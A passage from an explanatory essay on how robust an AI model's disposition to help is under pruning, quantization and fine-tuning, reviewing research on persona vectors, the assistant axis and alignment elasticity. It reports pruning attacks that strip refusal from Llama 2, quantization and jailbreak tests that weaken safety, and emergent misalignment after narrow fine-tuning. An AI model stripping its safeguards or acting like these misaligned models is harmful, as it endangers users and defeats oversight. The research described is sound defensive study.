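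- For pruning, the researchers deleted attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, at random and then retrained the network for 1,000 steps. The resulting curves were so uneven that they did not compare them with λ.

The evidence therefore supports λ as a measure of compressibility well for quantization but only weakly for pruning. Even for quantization, the estimates are useful only for comparison, because they come out in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights. If λ were 500 for the largest model, the formula would give less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight at a tolerance of 0.5, which no grid can achieve.

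Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may be systematically wrong, that they depend on the sampler's settings, and that the theory behind the sampler does not fully cover neural networks. The method can be accurate for deep linear networks, a simplified kind for which mathematicians know the true value. But in tests on individual attention heads, *From Global to Local* (2025) found that the standard sampler might give plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning signs. A variant that adapts its step sizes, like the one in the Pythia experiments, failed visibly when the steps were too large.

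### What average loss leaves out

Even if these problems were solved and engineers knew exactly how far they could compress a model before its loss rose by 0.5, they would still know little about whether the model was trying to help.

Most of what a language model writes looks the same whatever it is trying to do. An assistant that means well and one that doesn't will both put "the" in the same places, and will usually agree on the capital of France. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disposition to help makes a difference on one token in 10,000, perhaps where the model either admits to a mistake or hides it. Before compression, the model gives the honest token a probability of 0.99, and afterwards 0.01. On that token the loss rises by

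ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats.

Averaged over 10,000 tokens, the increase is about 0.00046 nats, roughly a thousandth of the tolerance in the Pythia experiments. The model would have almost completely stopped admitting its mistakes, but the measurement would barely change. A tolerance of 0.5 would allow the same collapse on 11 per cent of all tokens if the rest were unchanged.

Conversely, a model might exceed the tolerance by forgetting thousands of memorised passages, yet remain just as disposed to help. Urdshals and colleagues make a similar point about capabilities. Memorised text takes up a large share of a model's capacity, so a limit based on overall loss may be too cautious for any one skill. They write that lossy compression is "always defined relative to a specific loss function on a particular dataset".

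Rare dispositions are also at a disadvantage in the two-part code. Suppose that adding the disposition raises λ by 100 and saves 0.00046 nats per token. If each token counts as one data point, the sender saves 0.00046n nats on the data but needs 100 ln n more nats to describe the more complicated weights. The shortest code therefore leaves the disposition out until n exceeds about 3.3 million tokens, even though describing it would take few nats compared with the rest of the network. Learning theorists can explain such trade-offs well for Bayesian inference, but for the way engineers actually train networks the evidence is only experimental.

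The Pythia models also received no training as assistants, only training to predict text. Developers usually rely on later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to make a model helpful, so the experiments did not test how compressible a model is after that stage. Urdshals and colleagues note that their framework does not yet explain what models gain from this later training.

One could instead estimate λ for a measure closer to the disposition. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) estimates it for regret, the reward a system misses by not acting as well as it could, rather than for next-token loss. A similar estimate for helpfulness would need a score that separates trying to help from competence. The estimate makes sense only if the trained weights are at a local minimum of the chosen function, meaning that no small change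 to them lowers it. The weights of a network trained for something else might not be at such a minimum.

Even then, λ would be a single number. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* explains that two models with different λ must differ, but that two models with the same λ may or may not. A model that wants to help and a model that wants approval could have the same λ.

### Few directions, many bits

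Research on the character of language models appears to offer more direct evidence that helpfulness is simple. As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. The list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some character traits seem to correspond to single directions in that space.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers find these directions, known as persona vectors. An automated procedure takes a plain-language description of a trait and collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Developers can also use the vector to monitor whether a model's character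 is changing.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to the helpful assistant. They had three open models, with 27, 32 and 70 billion weights, play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. The models answered 240 questions as each character under five instructions, and the researchers averaged the activations for each character. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions were enough to account for 70 per cent of the variation between characters. The direction that accounted for the most variation ran from characters such as evaluators and consultants, which were close to the model's usual behaviour, to bards, ghosts and wanderers. The researchers then defined the assistant axis as the model's average activation when behaving normally minus its average over the characters it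 fully played.

Moving a model's activations along the axis changes its behaviour. Models told to play a harmful character gave harmful answers between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 4.5 per cent when asked the same questions without that instruction. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end substantially reduced the harmful answers. Pushing them the other way made the models more likely to stop identifying as AI systems. One model, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo when asked where it came from.

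A single direction still takes many bits to describe. In Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the three models, a direction in a layer's activations is a list of 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is about 131,000 bits, several hundred times the 200 bits it took to turn a known concept into a goal in the previous section's invented example.

Someone who already has the network can describe the direction much more briefly, by naming the trait and the procedure for finding it. This fits the idea that helpfulness is simple relative to background knowledge. But here the background knowledge is the network's 70 billion weights, and the direction's 8,192 numbers can't be interpreted without them.

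The effect of the axis depends on the rest of the network. Lu and colleagues took the axis from models trained as assistants and applied it to the corresponding base models, which had only learned to predict text. When a base model completed the phrase "My job is to", pushing it along the axis made it describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. They conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the training text, and that later training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

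A model's position on the axis also leaves out much about its intent. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis measures how much a model resembles its usual persona, which is good evidence of helpfulness only if that persona is helpful.

Lu and colleagues also found that models move along the axis during ordinary conversations. They had other AI systems play the user in 100 conversations per topic, each up to 15 turns long. When the topic was coding or writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end. When the user talked through emotional problems, or pressed the model on whether it was self-aware, all three models drifted well away from that end. The most recent message predicted well where the next response would fall on the axis. In a separate test, models that were further from the assistant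 end after one turn tended to give more harmful answers on the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

The weights don't change during this drift, so the disposition is closer to being masked than lost. But the drift is still evidence that a disposition can lie along one direction without being stable. Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers models towards the assistant character but "only loosely tethers them to it".

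The researchers could limit how far the models drifted down the axis with a method they call activation capping. When a model's activations fall below a chosen point on the axis, the method adds just enough of the axis to bring them back to that point. In the two models for which they report results, this cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They had to cap 8 of the 64 layers in one model and 16 of the 80 in the other, each along its own axis. Pruning and quantization change the activations from which researchers compute these axes, so engineers who shrank such a model would have to check whether the old axes and caps still worked.

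## Stability under noise, pruning and quantization

A disposition's robustness is how little it changes when a trained network's weights are perturbed in a stated way and by a stated amount. It also depends on which behaviour the experimenter measures. A chat model with weights rounded to 4 bits may write as well as before but refuse far fewer harmful requests, so it would look robust to an experimenter who tested only its writing.

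Let w be the weights, δ the perturbation and B(w) the chosen measure, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. For random noise, the usual quantity is the average change, B(w + δ) − B(w), over many perturbations of the same size. For an attacker who can choose which weights to change, it is the lowest value of that change that any perturbation of the same size can produce. The average can be close to zero while the lowest value is far below zero, because the attacker needs only one harmful perturbation among a vast number of harmless ones.

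Ordinary pruning and quantization fall between random noise and changes chosen to make a model less helpful. Nobody picks rounding errors for that purpose, but a rounding rule always produces the same errors for the same weights, and those errors may not act like typical noise.

### One bit stored five times

Suppose that a system's whole disposition is a single bit, and that 1 means "help". An engineer stores the bit five times, and the system follows the majority of the copies. Noise then flips each copy with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The system fails if three or more copies flip, which has probability

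10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856.

A single copy would fail with probability 0.1, nearly 12 times as often. A third design also stores five copies but helps only if all five are 1, so it fails if any copy flips, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

| Design | Description length of the disposition | Smallest store with the same behaviour when there is no noise | Probability of failure under noise |
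|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.1 |
| Five copies, majority decides | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.00856 |
| Five copies, all must agree | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.41 |

The designs all have the same description length, so it can't predict which will survive. Both five-copy designs are compressible, since an engineer can delete four copies without changing what the system does when there is no noise. But deleting them removes the majority design's robustness and makes the design that needs agreement more robust.

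Information theory separates compression from error protection. Source coding removes redundancy from a message to make it as short as possible. Channel coding then adds redundancy back in a pattern that lets the receiver correct errors. When noise flips each bit with probability 0.1, a stored bit can carry at most about 0.53 bits of message. For long messages, good codes need only about 1.9 stored bits per message bit to make errors as rare as desired, which is far more efficient than repeating each bit five times.

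Engineers who store files can deliberately remove redundancy to save space and add redundancy to protect against errors. In a trained network, nobody has decided which redundancy protects the disposition to help, so an engineer who prunes weights that seem to do nothing may be removing redundancy that would have protected the disposition from later damage.

Redundancy that protects against random noise can still fail against an attacker. If the five copies are scattered through a file of 10,000 bits, flipping three bits at random overturns the majority about once in 17 billion attempts, but someone who knows where the copies are can do it on the first attempt.

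### Noise stability and compressibility

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, proved that networks with certain kinds of stability under noise can be compressed, which links robustness to compressibility in one direction. They call a classifier compressible if some classifier from a smaller family gives nearly the same scores on every training example. Their theory adds noise to the numbers that pass between layers. When they added noise to a layer of an image classifier, at a tenth of the size of the layer's input, its relative effect shrank rapidly in later layers. Layers that dampen noise also dampen the errors that compression introduces, so the layers before them can tolerate rougher compression.

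Their simplest example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the results and answers according to the sign of the total. Suppose it has a million weights of 0.001 each, the squares of the numbers in any input add up to 1, and the total is always at least 0.1 away from zero. This margin makes the classifier stable, because a small disturbance can't change the sign.

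Compression keeps each of the classifier's weights with probability 0.0008, raises those it keeps to 1.25, and sets the rest to zero. The average value of each weight is still 0.0008 × 1.25 = 0.001, but only about 800 of the million weights are left. For any given input, the chance that the total moves by 0.1 or more is at most one in eight. In general, a margin of γ requires about 8/γ² weights, so halving the margin quadruples the number. Arora and colleagues also give a version that uses a fixed random transformation to make errors on a given input much rarer.

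For full networks, the theory gives a rough estimate of how many weights each layer needs. In a 19-layer image classifier, the estimate for the twelfth layer was about 1 per cent of its 2.4 million weights, ignoring constant factors. For the fourth and sixth layers, the estimate was higher than the actual number of weights.

A compressible network need not be robust. Compressibility only means that a smaller network exists that gives nearly the same answers. The original may still fail when disturbed, as in the design where all five copies must agree, and the smaller network may not be robust either.

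The compressed network has to match the original only on the training examples, so it could behave differently elsewhere. Arora and colleagues used compression to derive an upper limit on how often a network errs on new examples, but their limit applied to the compressed network, not the original. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the limit to the original. Such limits concern only the average error on examples like those in training.

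The flatness of the loss around the trained weights can be a misleading measure of robustness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed why, using networks whose units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights going into such units by a positive number α and dividing the weights coming out by α leaves the function the network computes exactly the same.

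For example, the earlier network with weights of 1,000 and 0.001 computes the same function as one with two weights of 1. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, and the input and correct output are both 1, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)² and its curvature in the direction of w₂ is 2w₁². The curvature is 2 when both weights are 1, and 2 million when they are 1,000 and 0.001. The choice of α can make the minimum as sharp as one likes. Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss doesn't help, because that volume is infinite for every such minimum.

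The local learning coefficient is the same for both pairs, yet a small fixed change to w₂ does far more damage to the second. A 1 per cent change to w₂ affects both equally. Perturbation sizes therefore have to be stated as either absolute or proportional to each weight. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure that does not depend on such rescaling. In synthetic tasks, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that models can generalise perfectly whether their minima are sharp or flat. The robustness of a disposition should therefore be tested by perturbing the network and watching its behaviour.

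### Removing refusal from Llama 2

Experiments of this kind on chat models usually measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, for parts that matter for safe behaviour but not for general ability. These parts made up about 3 per cent of the individual weights and about 2.5 per cent of the ranks, the independent components that add up to a weight matrix.

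Removing these parts raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to over 90 per cent. In the 7-billion-weight model, average accuracy on six tests of language understanding and reasoning stayed above 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent before. One of the modified models still scored 58 per cent, yet it complied with 71 per cent of harmful requests in ordinary use and with over 90 per cent when the researchers also used known methods for getting round refusals.

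When the researchers deleted 10 per cent of the weights at random, accuracy fell below 50 per cent and safety also declined noticeably. Targeted pruning, by contrast, could remove refusal and leave most of the model's ability. But deleting the weights that mattered most for safety, without sparing those that also mattered for general ability, cut accuracy to about 35 per cent.

Wei and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour may be brittle because the safety-specific weights are sparse. This is plausible for attacks that target those weights, but it doesn't explain fragility under random damage, because deleting 3 per cent of all weights at random leaves about 97 per cent of the safety-specific ones intact. The suggestion also explains less about fine-tuning, which in their experiments could weaken refusal even when most of those weights stayed fixed.

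Harmful behaviour can also be sparse. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that harmful compliance in several chat models depended on a far smaller share of the weights. Pruning these weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers tried to bypass the model's refusals. Pruning a random set of similar magnitude did not. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. So if sparsity makes a disposition fragile, this applies to bad dispositions as well as good ones.

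This sparsity appeared mainly in models trained for safety, which suggests that training influences how widely a disposition is spread across a network. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried to spread refusal more widely by gradually removing safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning and training the rest of the network to take over their function. Across four models, this reduced the success rate of some attacks by up to 90 per cent.

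*Mask2Shield* (2026) describes a similar method, which trains a model to refuse while its main safety neurons are switched off. Before this training, pruning attacks succeeded on 80 to 279 of 313 prompts, depending on the model. Afterwards they succeeded on 1 to 44, even though the attacker searched again for the critical neurons. Both methods resemble storing the bit in more places. They change how robust refusal is without requiring a different description of what the model should refuse.

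These results bear on trying to help only to the extent that refusal is a good proxy for intent. A model that refuses a user's harmful request isn't doing what that user wants, though it may be doing what its developers want. A model could also stop refusing and still try to help its users, or refuse out of habit without trying to help anyone. The Llama 2 experiments also used a crude test for refusal, which counted an answer as compliance if it lacked certain phrases typical of refusals.

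Refusal is still a useful test case because developers train it deliberately and it concerns what a model will do as well as what it can do. If a model can explain why a request is dangerous but complies anyway, a lack of competence does not explain the failure. The Llama 2 results therefore show that a trained disposition does not always survive damage that leaves ability mostly intact, but they do not measure how robust the intention to help is.

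### Quantized chat models

Engineers routinely quantize models but rarely delete safety weights deliberately. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined whether good writing after quantization reliably indicates that refusal has survived. The study compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. It measured quality by how coherent the answers were and how similar they were to reference texts.

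In ten combinations, refusal of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points, while similarity to the reference texts either rose or fell only slightly, by no more than about 2 points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, which analyse sample text to decide how to round weights to 4 bits. The largest fall in refusal, 68 points, was in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, whose answers moved 8 points closer to the reference texts.

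GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, did much less damage at 5 to 8 bits per weight. Based on a language model's labels of the answers, the refusal rate changed by at most 3 points, compared with up to 57 points under AWQ or GPTQ. Across the study, each quality measure correlated positively with each safety measure in some models and negatively in others, so no quality score could replace a direct test of safety.

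Refusal in chat models depends heavily on a single direction in the activations, similar to the assistant axis. Kadadekar also examined this direction in some of the quantized models and found it almost unchanged in all of them, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97 (1 means the same direction), even where refusal had collapsed. Part of the mechanism behind refusal therefore seemed to be intact, which is some evidence that quantization had masked the disposition instead of erasing it. However, the study doesn't show that the rest of the mechanism survived.

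Quantization can also expose information that training had only hidden. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which quantized models recovered up to 83 per cent of the sensitive information that developers had tried to make them forget. It also points out that engineers usually quantize a model to minimise the difference between its numerical outputs and the original's, an objective that does not measure whether its behaviour has changed.

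Even the direction of the change varies. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with 4-bit copies of themselves. In one test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer to a harmful request and recorded whether the model carried on. Qwen2.5-3B did so for 18.0 per cent of requests at full precision and 24.2 per cent at 4 bits, as judged by another language model. The increase was 19 percentage points when judged by human labels, but the margin of error was wide and Kaya was the only labeller.

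A separate test used jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get round a model's refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of them at full precision and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. But the 4-bit copy also refused nearly 6 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, which made it less helpful. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

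Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have had these effects. For each of the two affected models, Kaya made six copies with artificial errors as large as the real rounding errors, three using the real errors in shuffled order and three using random noise. On average, the artificial errors changed compliance by +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B, both close to zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed the effect roughly in proportion, and reversing their sign appeared to reverse it, though neither reversed result was significant by itself. The pattern of the rounding errors therefore mattered as well as their size.

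Although the average change was near zero, individual copies of Llama-3.2-3B with artificial errors ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more. Someone who deploys one copy therefore can't rely on the average to know that it is safe.

Loss was a poor indicator of changes in behavior. With rounding errors at half their real size, Llama-3.2-3B's average loss on ordinary answers rose by only 0.005 nats per token, a hundredth of the tolerance in the Pythia experiments, but its compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

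Safety held up better at 8 bits than at 4. After Kaya corrected for the number of tests, none of the 8-bit copies showed a significant change in its overall rate. In the test with a supplied opening, the judged label changed on 3 to 10 per cent of individual prompts, but changes in opposite directions cancelled out. At 4 bits, the most common GGUF format did not shift either of the affected models. Kaya found nothing that predicted which 4-bit copies would shift, and recommends comparing each copy with its original.

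Studies of pure noise also have mixed results. Peng and colleagues (2024), whom Kaya cites, found that random changes to the weights left average safety intact within a basin around the trained model. This basin, unlike Christiano's, is in the space of weights. But Shahani and colleagues (2025), whom Kaya also cites, found that noise in the activations degrades safe behaviour. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that quantization, weight noise or hardware faults may weaken it. These findings need not conflict, because the noise differs in size and in where it is applied.

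*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier quantization studies and finds no consistent effect on safety from rounding a finished model without further training. Methods that train the model to cope with the rounding tend to make safety worse, and the extra training itself may cause some of the damage.

### Pruning and rare cases

The most favourable evidence for the claim comes from *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), in which Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small chat models (1.2 to 1.7 billion weights). They measured safety as the average of the share of unsafe requests a model refused and the share of harmless ones it answered. A model that refuses everything, or nothing, scores 50 per cent, so they corrected the results for this baseline.

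After the cut and before any repair, the models kept between 29 and 64 per cent of their safety score, which reflects the ability to tell which requests to refuse. They kept at most 7 per cent of their score in mathematics and at most 5 per cent in function calling, which requires a model to operate other software correctly.

The loss of safety was still large, with the Llama model's uncorrected score falling from 83 per cent to about 62 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent baseline. Safety may also have survived more because the task is easy than because good intentions are special. Choosing between refusing and answering is simpler than doing a calculation in which every step has to be right. The ability to follow formatting instructions held up about as well as safety did.

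Pruning can weaken or strengthen refusal, depending on which parts of the model it removes. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) pruned three models with 7 to 14 billion weights by 30 per cent. Sparing the circuits most important for alignment led to refusal rates up to 50 per cent higher than those of a standard method using the same amount of computation. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning aimed at unsafe behaviour raised refusal on one set of harmful requests from 55.7 to 93.2 per cent.

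Average scores of this kind can hide damage to unusual cases. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) investigated this in image classifiers, where they could check each category separately. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Pruning 90 per cent of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7 to 72.6 per cent, but in 637 categories accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some categories gained relative to the rest, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

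About 50 of 1,000 categories would pass the researchers' significance test by chance. When they stored the weights with 16 bits, which hardly changes a network, 58 passed, a result consistent with no effect. When they pruned half the weights, 170 passed, though average accuracy fell by less than one point. Quantization to 8 bits produced 119 or 144, depending on the method, so it affected the categories less unevenly than heavy pruning did.

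Hooker and colleagues also identified images for which the pruned networks usually gave a different answer from the unpruned ones. At 90 per cent pruning, these were about a tenth of the test images. Even with 16-bit storage the figure was 4 per cent, so some of the differences probably reflect ordinary variation between networks. The affected images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only 40 per cent of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent of all images.

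Eighty-five volunteers examined a sample and judged that 44 per cent of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 per cent of the others. They also found more wrong or inadequate labels among the affected images, so some of the changed answers may not have been worse. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression reduces accuracy on the "long tail" of less frequent cases.

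Many of the situations that test an intention to help are also uncommon and require fine distinctions. An assistant may have to decide whether to mention a mistake nobody has noticed, or whether a user who asks for reassurance would rather have the truth. If pruning affects language models as it affected these classifiers, a model's behavior in such cases could change before its responses to a standard set of blatantly harmful requests do.

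## Stability under further training

Fine-tuning differs from noise because gradient descent moves all the weights together in the direction that lowers the loss on the new data fastest. If lowering that loss requires different behaviour, moving the weights in this direction changes behaviour quickly.

Suppose a network has a billion weights, and its refusals are sensitive to movement along only 100 directions in the space of weights. On average, one ten-millionth of a random step's squared length lies along those directions. Near the trained weights, the damage grows with the square of the distance moved along those directions, so a step of the same length taken entirely along them does ten million times as much damage as a random one. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use a calculation of this kind to show that fine-tuning on an unrelated task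 would almost never harm safety if it moved the weights at random. In practice, such fine-tuning often does harm safety, and they cite experiments in which 100 harmless instruction-following examples were enough to weaken a chat model's refusals.

Their explanation is that training can start out missing the sensitive directions and then bend towards them. For example, suppose a network has two weights, u for the new task and v for refusal, both starting at 0. Let the fine-tuning loss be −u − cuv, where c is a constant. At first, training pushes only on u, because the slope in the direction of v is proportional to u, which is still 0. As u grows, training begins to push on v as well. After a short time t, u is about t and v is about ct²/2. If the damage to refusal is proportional to v², it is proportional to t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Refusal would therefore look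 stable for a while and then fall quickly.

Springer and colleagues prove that the damage grows at least this fast early in training under three conditions: the safe behaviour depends on a few sharply curved directions in weight space, the first training steps barely move the weights along those directions, and the curvature of the new task's loss bends the training path towards them. The damage follows only where the third condition holds, although they call it inevitable. Checking that condition in a model with billions of weights currently takes too much computation.

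Their experiments test a simpler prediction. They fine-tuned two chat models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets and calculated how far the weights had moved along the sensitive directions. When training could change all the weights, this overlap mostly separated the datasets that did a lot of harm from those that did little, with one exception. It predicted harm poorly for LoRA, a method that uses less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. All the fine-tuning made the models more harmful to some degree, even when the data were dialogue summaries or school mathematics.

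### Elasticity

Another explanation for why alignment is fragile is the amount of data behind a disposition. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, describe language models as elastic, meaning that after further fine-tuning the models tend to return to the behaviour they had after pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

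In their theory, Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compressor of several datasets at once. They arrange the possible responses in a tree, cut the tree off at a depth that grows with the size of the model, and give common responses shorter codes. The probabilities in the tree are averaged across the datasets, weighted by dataset size, so a large dataset influences the codes far more than a small one.

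Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million examples support one habit, a thousand support another, and 100 new examples contradict each. A compressor that uses observed frequencies then gives the first habit a probability of 1,000,000/1,000,100 and the second a probability of 1,000/1,100. An example of the first habit takes 0.00014 bits more to describe than before, and an example of the second takes 0.14 bits more. The increase is about a thousand times larger for the second habit because a thousandth as many examples support it.

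The theorem has the same form. Let D₁ be a large dataset, such as the pre-training text, D₂ a much smaller one used for alignment, and D₃ a new one that is smaller still. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two, and l is the size of D₃ relative to D₂, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁|/|D₂|.

The symbol Θ means that the two sides stay within constant factors of each other, so a small new dataset disturbs each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the earlier dataset's size. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a soft spring further than a stiff one.

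The proof assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this as the main theoretical limitation. A bigger gap between the theorem and practice is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Engineers usually fine-tune a model on the new data alone, so the old data no longer reinforce the earlier behaviour.

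The theorem also states that both measures change in the same direction, and this part appears to be wrong. Ji and colleagues assume that the new data are statistically independent of the old. Since the combined distribution is the size-weighted average of the datasets, their own integrals then give

k · dγ₁/dl + dγ₂/dl = 0 at l = 0.

If one dataset becomes harder to compress, the other must become easier, and working through the signs shows that the large dataset becomes slightly harder and the small one easier. The inverse proportion still holds, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that unrelated data will undo alignment. The small dataset loses the most compression only if the new data contradict it, as they do in the invented example.

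The experiments are therefore more important than the proof. To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models and saved three versions of each along the way. They trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, which continues the alignment, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones, which reverses it. Training loss was lower going back in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. Some gaps were tiny, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different target texts, so if the earlier versions' answers are more predictable, the loss would be lower going back even without any pull towards pre-training.

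Ji and colleagues tested for rebound more directly. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (either favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower than those of models that had seen fewer. The decline then slowed, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were again close to their pre-trained behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pre-training. When the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, the models rebounded towards positive ones.

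On this account, a disposition's stability depends on how much data supports it, not on how short its description is. Neither the theorem nor the invented example includes a term for the length of a habit's description. "Try to help" could be the shortest goal a model has and still be lost in further training, if a few thousand examples established it and trillions of tokens of text favor other behavior. But helpfulness may have more data behind it than that, because Lu and colleagues traced the assistant axis mainly to helpful human characters in the pre-training text.

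Models trained on 10,000 positive examples rebounded harder than those trained on 1,000, so a larger dataset doesn't always make the trained behavior more stable. Ji and colleagues say this happened because the models with more positive training had moved further from their pre-trained state. That may be right, but it makes distance from pre-training a second factor alongside dataset size. The tasks were narrow, and none tested whether a model was trying to help anyone. The models had at most 13 billion weights, apart from one run with a 72-billion-weight model on film reviews.

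Evidence on the effect of longer pre-training is also mixed. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pre-training can make language models less stable during fine-tuning. Stability here means that two slightly different training runs end up in the same region of weight space, so the result doesn't directly contradict Ji and colleagues. But it suggests that more pre-training data doesn't necessarily make a model more stable in every respect.

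### The variety of the data

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, keep the idea of rebound but attribute it to a different cause. Each step of supervised fine-tuning shifts probability from the model's current answers to the answers in the data. The more the model concentrates its probability on a few answers, the more strongly each step pushes their probability down.

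In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound is

R = −pA + (1 − p)B,

where p is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens when the answer will be aligned, and B is the same sum when it will not. Suppose that p is 0.9 and B is 0.1. If every aligned answer opens with the same token, A is 1 and R is −0.89. If ten openings are equally common, A is 0.1 and R is −0.08. The model with the stock opening has a rebound about eleven times as strong.

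To test this, Huang and colleagues built four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles, and used them to train models with 2 and 8 billion weights. The models trained on varied answers became safer and lost their safety more slowly, whether they were later trained on unsafe answers or on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces in their formula directly, so the experiments support only its qualitative predictions.

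The result suggests that training a model to help in many different ways would make helpfulness more durable than training it to repeat one stock phrase. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the later training examples that cause most of the reversion are those whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would have said. The number of later examples is therefore a crude predictor of how much of a disposition will survive.

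### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior in almost every area. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. When users asked it about topics unrelated to programming, it sometimes recommended violence as a quick way to get money, or argued that humanity should be wiped out. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other data.

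Such fine-tuning may make a model less competent rather than less well-meaning. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. They left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, and measured knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following separately. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers.

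Their measure of change is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible rise. If a model deceives in 50 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and in 70 per cent afterwards, the change is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the change ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B. It was close to zero in the control models.

Lost ability may explain some of this, but not all. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on the ability tests, so part of its high score may reflect lost competence. But Llama-3.3-70B lost only 1.7 points and still had the second-highest score, 0.306. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability as Ministral-3-14B, but its conduct changed less than half as much. All the models also became less coherent, and Domingues and colleagues scored only coherent answers, so the scored answers may not be typical. They found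 no clear relationship with model size, so Ji and colleagues' finding on size may not extend to other kinds of fine-tuning.

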